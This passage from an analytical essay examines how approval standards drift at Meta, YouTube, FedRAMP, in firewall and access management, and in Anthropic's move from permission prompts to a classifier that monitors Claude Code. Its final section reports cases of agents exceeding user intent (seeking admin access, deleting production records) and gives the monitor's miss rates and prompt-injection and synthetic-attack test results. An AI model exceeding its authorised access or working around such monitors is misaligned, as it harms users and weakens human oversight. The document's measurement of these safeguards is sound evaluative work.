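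Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the highest legal risk, so the $135 million allowance would have covered less than 4% of that revenue. Revenue from honest advertisements that Meta blocked by mistake also counted against the limit. If those mistakes made up a fifth of the losses, only $108 million would have been left for blocking fraud. Banning a big fraudster would also use up far more of the allowance than banning a small one, which gave the team a reason to leave the worst offenders alone.

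Some evidence suggests that the limit was flexible. In 2025 Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns that together had brought in $67 million a month. If Meta counted all of that as lost revenue, the removals alone would have used up the allowance in about two months. Other advertisers may have bought the space, which would have reduced the loss, or the limit may have been as soft as Stone said. But the manager had told staff to be cautious, and even a soft limit can have that effect.

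Meta's vetting team kept its formal authority to ban fraudsters, but whoever set its allowance for lost revenue held much of the real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an approver loses real authority by knowing too little. Meta's staff could know that an advertiser was a fraud and still be unable to ban it because the lost revenue would exceed the allowance.

A planted advertisement might reveal the effects of a limit like this, though comparing Meta's advertising policies from two different years wouldn't reveal the limit itself. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tried something similar in November 2025. He bought advertisements promising a 10% weekly return, which Meta's rules prohibit, through agencies with access to specially protected accounts. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people. For these accounts, Meta waited for a human review before removing a suspicious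 advertisement, much as it did for posts under cross-check. Horwitz's purchases show that this protection could help a fraudster, but they are too few to establish a failure rate.

### China and Taiwan

In 2024, Meta sold Chinese companies more than $18 billion of advertising shown to users in other countries. It calculated that about 19% of this revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special enforcement team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. According to a document from late 2024, Meta asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

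Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered it closed but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. The evidence of drift is still strong, because Meta knew the advertisements were harmful and had a method that halved them, and Reuters found no sign of a better safeguard that would have justified dropping that method.

According to a May 2025 document, Meta staff had found 800 accounts that ran $28 million of prohibited ads in a month, most of it under the protection Meta gave its agency partners. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the partners, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million of the ads, and wanted to confirm first that colleagues working on advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said the figures weren't final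 and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

Written records rarely give the deployer's revenue as the reason for leniency. Researchers studying drug approvals had to infer the effect of pressure from the dates. At Meta, an approver asked the deployer for permission to enforce a rule.

Financial pressure could also lead Meta to tighten its controls on advertisers. In 2024 Taiwan required large platforms to verify the identity of every advertiser, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the law would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. The Taiwanese government says investment scam advertisements fell by 96% under its stricter regulations, although it also introduced its own scanning system and a reporting portal.

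Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. It decided to verify them only where the law required it. The company found in tests that when Taiwan blocked an advertiser, Meta's software showed more of that advertiser's ads to people elsewhere. A stricter rule in one country therefore moved some of the fraud and some of the revenue to countries without one.

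Meta tightened some enforcement without a law requiring it. Late in 2024 it stopped, for a second time, approving new Chinese advertising agencies after finding that half of the advertising from recently approved ones broke its rules. It also planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams and other banned advertising from 10.1% in 2024 to 5.8% in 2027. That would be real progress, but the plan accepted several more years of revenue from advertising that Meta prohibited.

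### YouTube doubles a threshold

YouTube, which belongs to Google, has long allowed some videos to break its rules if they have enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value, and it makes similar exceptions for videos in the public interest. Until December 2024, moderators removed a public-interest video if a quarter of it broke the rules. YouTube then raised the threshold to half. It told moderators about the change in training material but did not announce it publicly. The change became known when the New York Times saw the material, as reported in The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

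Free expression is a good argument for the change. Voters have good reason to want to see what their officials say, especially when the officials are wrong. Suppose residents spend 20 minutes of a one-hour council meeting repeating false claims about vaccines. Under the old threshold, YouTube would remove the whole recording, including 40 minutes of legitimate public business. During the pandemic, it removed recordings of local council meetings and a discussion between Florida's governor and a panel of scientists.

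The public-interest category is broad, covering discussion of elections, race, gender, abortion, immigration and other issues, so a one-hour political podcast may now contain almost 30 minutes of prohibited material. The share of a video that breaks the rules is also a poor measure of harm, since a threat takes only a few seconds.

The training material also told moderators to lean against restricting a video when the value of free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to take doubtful cases to their superiors instead of removing them. One approved example was a video of more than three hours in which a commentator imagined the execution of South Korea's former president. Another was a 43-minute video containing a slur about a transgender person. As described, the offending parts were far shorter than a quarter of either video, so both could have passed the old threshold. The instruction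 to lean towards leaving videos up may therefore matter more than raising the threshold from a quarter to a half.

### Revenue, politics or a change of mind?

Republican politicians had complained about YouTube's moderation for years, and YouTube introduced the new threshold between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. In January 2025, Meta ended a fact-checking programme. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the New York Times that such changes were really about profit, because they cut moderation costs and leave more material online to attract users. Political pressure, revenue and a sincere belief in free speech all favoured the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which of them caused it.

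These causes should leave different patterns, however. If revenue is the main cause, big spenders should get more chances, and rules should be stricter where fines exceed profits. Meta's advertising enforcement fits this pattern well. If politicians are the cause, rules should loosen on the subjects they complain about, soon after they gain power, and tighten again when their opponents win. A company that has honestly changed its mind should apply the new standard equally to people with no money or influence, including those the government dislikes, and normally be willing to defend it in public.

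The timing and secrecy of YouTube's change fit the political explanation, but the exception covers political discussion from any side. YouTube had also already dropped some rules on Covid misinformation in 2023, when a Democrat was president, and begun allowing rule-breaking clips of candidates before the 2024 election. Political pressure probably affected when YouTube acted and how far it went, but it may have pushed the company in a direction it was already going. The exception doesn't depend on how much a channel earns, and unlike Meta's documents, the reported training material doesn't give revenue as a reason.

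YouTube gave more weight to speech and less to the risk of harm, but it did not report a new safeguard or new evidence that the videos were safer than it had thought. Such a change can be reasonable, as when a cancer patient accepts a riskier drug, so "drift" is an awkward name for it. Someone who thinks the old rules suppressed legitimate debate will see the change as a correction, and data about harm alone can't settle that disagreement.

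YouTube also tightened some rules. In 2025 it prohibited content that directs people to gambling websites. It removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first three months of that year, 22% more than a year earlier, although people may have uploaded more of them. In December 2025 it published fuller criteria for its exceptions, including those for public-interest content (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*), which makes later changes easier for outsiders to notice.

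### How Meta approved its chatbots' rules

When Meta began offering AI chatbots, its staff had to decide what its own products could say, as well as what users could post. Their rules for the chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", told employees and contractors what to accept when building and training them. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the document.

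In August 2025 Reuters revealed that the document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and gave examples of acceptable romantic role play with a minor. It did not allow them to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the passages were erroneous, contradicted the company's policies and should never have been included.

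Two people familiar with the discussions said that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded product managers for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's desire for people to use the chatbots more.

The approvers may have noticed the passages and accepted them because they knew what Zuckerberg wanted. Or they may have signed a very long document after reading only the parts that concerned their own departments, with no department feeling responsible for all of it. Neither explanation is reassuring, though Stone's description of the passages as mistakes fits the second better.

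It isn't clear that these rules were widened, because no earlier, stricter version is public. They may have been too loose from the start. But Meta withdrew the passages after a journalist asked about them, without any new research on how such conversations affect children, so the approvers could have seen the problem before they signed.

Meta left other permissions in place at the time, including romantic role play with adults, and the document did not forbid chatbots from claiming to be real people. In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke, set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later.

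## Why do security exceptions accumulate?

Security exceptions accumulated in computer systems long before Meta made its lists of protected accounts, and researchers have measured parts of the problem. The approver is usually a security officer, a system administrator or the manager who owns a system. The deployer is the team that can't work until it gets access.

### How an exception is made

Suppose the software company has a firewall, which controls what network traffic may pass in and out, and a rule that nobody outside may connect to the payments server. The server develops a fault that only the supplier's engineers, who work in another city, can fix. The payments team asks for an exception. The manager who owns the server signs a risk acceptance, a record that the company knows about the danger and has decided to tolerate it. An administrator then adds a line to the firewall that lets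 the supplier in. If the team leaves the expiry date on the form blank, the supplier may still be able to connect two years later, when the company has stopped doing business with it.

Everyone acted sensibly that Friday. But the manager who signed is also responsible for keeping payments running, so the approver is also partly the deployer. An attacker who breaks into the payments server may also reach the rest of the network, so the manager accepted a risk for colleagues who never heard about the request.

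A single exception usually adds little risk, which makes it hard to refuse. Suppose each one gives attackers a 0.1% chance of getting in during a year, independently of the others. Ten exceptions give them a 1% chance, and 500 give them a 39% chance. But a security officer who refuses the next one still has to explain why it matters more than the ones already approved.

### Fixes that grant too much

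Administrators often make security exceptions without a formal request. For example, an employee who can't open a file calls an administrator, who changes settings until the error message goes away. Xu and colleagues found in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) that administrators often fix such problems by granting more access than the person needs. Shen, Shan and Zhou report in *Multiview* that 38.1% of the fixes in that study created a security weakness. The share among all such fixes may be lower, because the cases came from online forums, where people probably ask about harder problems than most.

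Xu and colleagues blame trial and error, which administrators resort to because error messages give too little information. Shen and colleagues give the example of Alice, a volunteer who needs to read one year's applications on a web server that only staff may use. The administrator could write a new rule for that year's folder, but it is easier to let her read every year's applications, or to add her to the staff group, which gives her access to everything else staff can see. Any of these changes would end her complaint. When someone asked on a forum about a similar refusal, the most popular answer was to switch off the server's access control completely.

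When a setting is too strict, users complain to the administrator within minutes. They rarely complain about having too much access, so the administrator may not learn that a setting is too loose until after a break-in.

Shen and colleagues gave five real problems of this kind to 20 people, a mix of professionals and graduate students. For half of the attempts, they had a report from a program that listed possible fixes and showed what else each would allow. Of the 50 attempts made without the report, 22 were insecure, compared with only one of those made with it. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a second experiment, with 32 administrators, in which more informative error messages cut the number of insecure fixes from 27 to one.

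These participants faced no pressure from a sales team, yet almost half of their unaided fixes in the first experiment were insecure. Some excess access therefore comes from ignorance, and a company could prevent much of it with better tools, without changing anyone's incentives. Pressure may well make the problem worse, since an administrator in a hurry has less time to look for the narrow fix, but these experiments didn't measure that.

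### What builds up in firewalls

Companies rarely let outsiders see their firewall rules, but Avishai Wool, a computer scientist who co-founded a company that sells firewall-checking software, had access to some and counted the errors. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) looked at one manufacturer's firewalls, and *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009) repeated the work on a larger scale.

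| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 37, from 2000–2001 | 84, from 2003–2005 |
| Manufacturers | Check Point | Check Point and Cisco |
| Kinds of error counted | 12 | 36 |
| How common errors were | Nine of the 12 kinds appeared in more than half of the firewalls | 42% let in Microsoft file-sharing traffic, a common route for worms; over 60% had a rule allowing any kind of traffic to any destination |
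| Effect of newer software | 7.17 errors on average, compared with 9.63 | None |

In the second study, the number of errors rose with the complexity of the rules. For a Cisco firewall, Wool measured complexity C as the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, and for a Check Point firewall by a comparable count of rules, connections and named objects. The best fit was

errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(C) − 10.

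A firewall with a complexity of 100 would have about six kinds of error, and one with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14.

Wool concludes that complex sets of rules are too hard for administrators to manage. This may be true, but firewalls with more rules could also show more errors even if administrators took equal care over every rule. Wool counted each kind of error once per firewall, however many rules contained it, and a firewall with ten times as many rules has more chances to contain each kind. Under either explanation, a set of permissions can become more dangerous as it grows, even if no approver lowers the standard for any request.

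Each of these studies looked at a single point in time, so they can't show that errors built up. The first contains a hint that they did. The expensive firewalls that ran on Sun computers tended to be the worst configured, although Wool had expected them to be the best because their buyers could probably afford better administrators. Wool suspected that these firewalls had longer histories, more administrators over the years and more complex rules. That would fit accumulation, but Wool suggested it after seeing the results, and the sample was small.

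The firewalls also came from organisations that had sought an audit, some probably because they knew their rules were messy. And Wool counted departures from general good practice without knowing each company's policy, so some "errors" may have been exceptions someone had approved.

Companies have since moved many of their systems to the cloud, where they rent computing from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Access rules still aren't easy to write. The Internet Society describes a sample of forum posts about cloud configuration in which authentication and access control were the most common difficulty.

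### Why reviews leave old access in place

Employees also accumulate access as they change jobs. For *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, Sinclair, Smith and colleagues visited several banks and spent three weeks with one investment bank's security group. Staff there joked that they could trace a person's career from the systems the person could still use. When someone joined a department, a common solution was to copy the access of whichever colleague had the most. The researchers heard of cases in which 50% to 90% of the people who could use a given data store also had old access they no longer needed. These figures came from conversations about selected examples, so they aren't an estimate for banks in general.

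Old access can be dangerous when combined with new access. Sinclair and colleagues describe a clerk who is promoted but keeps the power to write cheques, to help out at busy times. If the new job includes editing the payment records, the clerk can steal money and hide the theft.

Companies try to deal with this through access reviews, in which managers periodically confirm or remove each employee's permissions. At the investment bank, each user had hundreds of permissions. A manager with 12 staff who each had 300 permissions would face 3,600 decisions, which would take ten hours at ten seconds per decision. Many of the permissions' descriptions were unclear or missing. Some employees didn't know the name of a program they used every day, because they opened it by clicking a green button.

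The manager also has little reason to remove anything. Suppose she is 95% sure that an employee no longer needs a permission. If she removes it and is wrong, the employee can't work and calls her to complain. If she keeps it, she will almost certainly never hear about it. The company might gain from the removal, but the safest choice for her is to tick "keep" for every permission.

This review cut most employees' active permissions by 30% to 50%, despite these reasons to expect reviews to confirm nearly everything. The bank had asked employees to review their own access first, and they voluntarily gave up 15% of their access to applications. They knew that their managers would check the list next, so an employee who kept something unnecessary risked looking careless. Sinclair and colleagues also credit the bank's culture, in which people wanted to protect the firm.

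The size of the cut suggests that a lot of unnecessary access had built up, but many employees also lost permissions they needed, sometimes because one program had a hidden dependency on access to another. Some business units took little part in the review. The security staff couldn't say how much safer the bank had become, because risk doesn't fall in proportion to the number of permissions removed.

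The review also began to go out of date before it was finished. Within a few months, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 organisational changes. The staff could finish only by reviewing a frozen copy of the records, which they updated a few times.

### A product too widely used to refuse

An approver may find an exception even harder to withdraw once a whole government relies on it. In 2011 the US government created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, to check the security of cloud services for all federal agencies. FedRAMP couldn't keep up with demand, and many agencies reviewed products themselves under its standards. They could use a product while FedRAMP was still examining it, which was in effect an exception without an expiry date.

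The Justice Department approved Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), which handles some of the government's most sensitive unclassified information, in early 2020. FedRAMP began its own review that April. In March 2026 ProPublica published an account of what followed, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

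FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where GCC High encrypts data as it moves between servers. They said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone, but they never got the detail they wanted even for email. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for the diagrams. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout.

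The process also relied on outside assessors that Microsoft chose and paid. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully check, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond.

In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. When the two sides met two months later, Melinda Rogers, the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Her department had deployed the product widely and couldn't easily abandon it, and other agencies and defence contractors had adopted it too. If hackers had broken in and FedRAMP hadn't approved the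 product, she would have been an obvious person to blame. Former officials say Rogers kept pressing FedRAMP to finish.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High. It found fundamental problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." But it wrote that "not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

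Microsoft told ProPublica it never received the team's criticisms and has met the conditions. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High, but said that the programme now has stronger oversight and that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. The Justice Department declined to comment. Rogers, who joined Microsoft in 2025, stands by her department's evaluation, and Microsoft says her hiring was unrelated to it.

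FedRAMP's approval of the Microsoft product is unusually clear evidence of drift. FedRAMP turned Microsoft away in 2023 but approved the product in 2024, even though two teams had examined it and neither could vouch for it. The main change was in the number of agencies that a refusal would hurt. The approval's conditions were a new safeguard, but FedRAMP now has only about two dozen staff, and its annual budget of $10 million is the lowest in a decade.

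The 2024 decision may still have been reasonable. Missing documents don't prove that a product is insecure, and the Justice Department considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centres. Suppose an approver sees a 10% chance of a flaw that would cause a loss of 100, and the product is worth 5 more than the alternatives (these figures are invented). The expected loss is 10, so the approver should refuse. Four years later, moving everyone to another product would cost 20. Refusing would now mean giving up 25 (the 5 in added value plus the 20 for the move) to avoid an expected loss of 10, so the approver should say yes on the same evidence.

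The more serious mistake was letting use of GCC High spread without limit before the review was complete, which also weakened FedRAMP's bargaining position. In Henry and Ottaviani's model of approval, a deployer gains nothing until it is approved, so it has a reason to produce evidence. Microsoft could already sell GCC High, and the government's online marketplace listed it as "in process". Microsoft still wanted full approval because some customers were getting nervous, but it could wait. FedRAMP might have kept more leverage if it had capped the number of agencies that could adopt the product during the review, or set an end date for permission to use it.

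### Do expiry dates work?

An expiry date reverses the default, so an exception ends unless someone argues for keeping it. Most entries on Meta's lists had expiry dates. If the payments team no longer uses its old supplier, it won't bother to renew the connection, and the security officer doesn't have to argue for ending it.

A company can also have a program withdraw any permission that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. This rule doesn't depend on what the permission is for, so managers don't have to understand the list. But it misses any permission that a team uses daily and shouldn't have. It would also remove an account that the finance department uses only once a year to close the books.

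The evidence that changing a default works is mostly indirect. Before Wool's first study, Check Point had released a version of its software that turned off three risky settings by default and added a set-up tool that prevented two more errors. Wool thought the average firewall would have at most five fewer errors. The actual difference was about two and a half, probably because companies that upgraded an existing firewall kept their old settings. Newer software made no difference in the second study, which counted only errors in rules that administrators wrote themselves, and the new defaults didn't affect those. By the same logic, a company that puts expiry dates only on new exceptions will keep all its old ones.

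Removing access automatically can also cause the hasty fixes that Xu and colleagues studied. Suppose a company withdraws 1,000 unused permissions, and 50 of them turn out to be necessary. If administrators restore 38% of those too broadly, the company ends up with 19 new weaknesses and 950 fewer old permissions. That is probably a good trade unless, in one of those 19 cases, an administrator followed the forum's advice and turned off access control altogether. The company can reduce this risk by recording exactly what it removed, so that an administrator can restore the same permission without guessing.

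Renewals make expiry dates less effective at limiting exceptions. Suppose a company grants 100 new exceptions a year, each lasting a year, and the security officer approves every renewal that teams request. If teams renew a share w of their exceptions each year, the total eventually settles at 100/(1 − w). The table shows this total and how long the officer can spend on each decision, new or renewed, with 500 hours a year for these decisions.

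| Share renewed each year | Exceptions in force | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 2.5 hours |
| 80% | 500 | 1 hour |
| 90% | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| 98% | 5,000 | 6 minutes |

Expiry dates can do harm if teams renew almost everything, because the officer then spends most of the year on old exceptions and has little time to examine new ones. Teams are likely to renew too much if renewing takes one click, since losing access is a nuisance and keeping it has no downside for them. If teams had to state on the renewal form when they last used the access and what they have done to stop needing it, they would at least have to check.

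Some work needs the same exception every year, so a high renewal rate may mean that the rule is wrong rather than that people are careless. NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row, and each waiver postponed the choice between fixing the joint and admitting that the shuttle would fly without a fix. A company could force that choice by allowing two renewals and sending the third request to someone who can change the rule or pay for a repair.

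Expiry can also depend on an event instead of a date. The investment bank planned to group permissions into roles, so that an employee who changed divisions would lose the old role and gain a new one. This would remove access as soon as it was no longer needed, rather than at the next annual review. But setting up the roles takes a lot of work. A large retail bank spent two years creating 11,000 of them for its nearly 22,000 applications. At another firm, a team estimated that it would need more roles than it had employees.

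## How have AI developers widened what agents may do without asking?

A developer who uses a coding agent may answer a few hundred permission prompts in a week, about as many as the exceptions a security officer may decide on in a year. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on these prompts and have since let their agents do more without asking a person.

### From prompts to a sandbox

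At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this seemed workable because most users were developers, who could tell what a command would do. But approval fatigue appeared within weeks. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

By October 2025, Claude Code let a few harmless commands run without a permission prompt, such as the one that displays a file. That month Anthropic added a sandbox, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives approval fatigue as one reason. Inside the sandbox, the agent can change files in the project folder and reach approved websites without asking. The operating system blocks everything else unless the user approves it. The sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84%.

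This let the agent run commands that nobody had looked at, but it came with a safeguard that works even when the user isn't paying attention. If a command tries to send source code to an unknown website, the operating system stops it.

### How users avoid the prompts

Users can also remove prompts themselves by setting allow-rules, which let chosen commands run without approval. A rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, or it might cover any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, the broader rule is close to permitting everything. Users can also turn off nearly all prompts and checks by starting Claude Code in bypass mode, using a setting with "dangerously" in its name.

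Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how common these choices had become by the summer of 2026.

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
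| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Among users, 49.5% had an allow-rule, including 5% who permitted any shell command and another 43% who permitted a whole programming language. Almost everyone who wrote a rule therefore let nearly anything through. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because most of the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and an attentive developer would approve those too. Anthropic cites users' rejection of 39% of plans as a sign that they can be critical when they are paying attention. But users often reject a plan because they want a different design, and the rejection option in Claude Code invites them to say what to change. They can therefore reject many plans and still have no objection to the commands that carry out the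 others.

In March 2026, Anthropic had reported an approval rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The two figures don't show that users became less careful, because Anthropic doesn't say whether both cover the same kinds of prompts and users. By August, many people had also stopped seeing prompts for commands covered by their own rules, which would change the mix of remaining prompts.

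Users also become more permissive with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often, though Anthropic says they also interrupt the agent more often. They may have learned when the agent needs watching, or they may be relying on too short a record without problems to justify much trust.

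### A classifier takes over the approvals

In Claude Code's auto mode, most approvals are handled by a classifier, a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic introduced the mode on March 24 as a preview for Team plan customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and extended it to the cheaper Pro plan in May. In June, it added customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). The mode became generally available on July 10.

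Users had to choose auto mode until August 14, when Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Organisations set up for US health-privacy rules still start with manual approval.

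Claude Code can read files and edit most of those in the project folder without any review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. In the March version, the classifier worked in two stages: a quick first check that erred on the side of blocking, and a slower second check that reviewed whatever the first had flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting permission prompts again.

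In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked it. The administrators Xu and colleagues studied often made the same mistake, but had no second reviewer.

Anthropic had to decide how many false alarms to accept. It tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

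That 17% is also imprecise, because with only 52 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who had been skipping permissions altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action by hand.

### The planted-command study

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how carefully people approve actions. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

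The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the rest of the comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If Anthropic had kept the testers and added the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Having a person click through every prompt therefore added almost nothing in this test. People might add more if they reviewed only the few actions the classifier flagged as doubtful, but the study didn't test that.

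Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change. This is the clearest measurement of checking that weakens while the rule stays the same. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even at the start.

The decline might also be partly due to differences between the testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of the fastest clickers.

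The study probably makes people look worse than they are at work. The testers had no stake in the code, and nothing in the test environment was worth protecting. A developer who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Anthropic also gains from the result, since it sells the agent and promotes auto mode as a way to let it work for hours unattended. Even so, real developers would have to be several times as careful as the testers to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

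A more serious limitation is that the planted commands were obviously dangerous. In most of the real cases that the classifier missed in March, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. People may do relatively better on ambiguous commands than on the planted ones, because they know what they meant and the classifier has to infer it.

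*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the preview version on such ambiguous cases, where the user's aim was clear but the limits of what the agent could touch were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the misses were edits to files in the project folder, which never reached the classifier. If an agent edits a deployment settings file, for instance, the change can alter a live system later, when another program applies the file. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so 81% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, and nobody tested people on the same scenarios. Anthropic's current rules partly close the gap on file edits, because the classifier now blocks commits that would leak secrets or expose more data once the change runs.

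### Evidence from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In this sample, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so comparing them can be misleading. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, 10,000 manual sessions would contain about six serious harms, and 10,000 auto mode sessions about seven. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates.

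People also choose the mode to suit the job. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more harm to production systems even if both modes are equally safe. But auto mode sessions run longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong, so a comparison of the two modes could be biased in either direction.

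Outside firms tested auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo then tried new ones that Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened version caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version would have missed, but it missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

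Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. If the ten repeats of a scenario add little information beyond the first, it is about 4%. Little of this result is due to auto mode's classifier, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models in bypass mode.

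Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day. But he points out that 11% of the planted commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation and prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm.

### Who the approver is now

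A developer who clicks "approve" wants the task finished, so the same person is both approver and deployer. The planted-command study measures how people perform in both roles together. It can't show how well a security team with no stake in the task would perform, or whether pressure from developers would wear that team down.

In each auto mode session, a classifier separate from the agent has the sole job of reviewing the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. Few human approvers have that protection. For example, an engineer who wants database access can explain to the approver at length why it is urgent.

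But Anthropic sells the agent and also writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions and the default lists of what to block and allow, so it holds much of the real authority over what Claude Code may do on a customer's computer. It chose to accept more misses in return for fewer interruptions, and it has a commercial reason to keep interruptions rare. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and Vorwerck says Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Anthropic would also suffer, though, if its agent deleted customers' data.

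Customers can take some of that authority back. They can add their own prohibitions, require a prompt for particular commands or turn auto mode off. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro and one at Garner Health kept a human check on messages that the agent sends to other people. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but the company considered letting them skip permissions outright too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Because the company refused, one engineer there started building an automatic reviewer as a safer alternative, before Anthropic released its own.

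A change of default can also widen what a customer's agents may do without asking, even if the customer decides nothing. Hightower, who writes about engineering with AI agents, notes that a company whose security policy is "the developer approves each action" loses that control when the default changes. Anthropic gave Enterprise customers more time and promised to email their administrators first. A small firm on the Team plan whose administrator had never set a default would have found its new sessions starting in auto mode.

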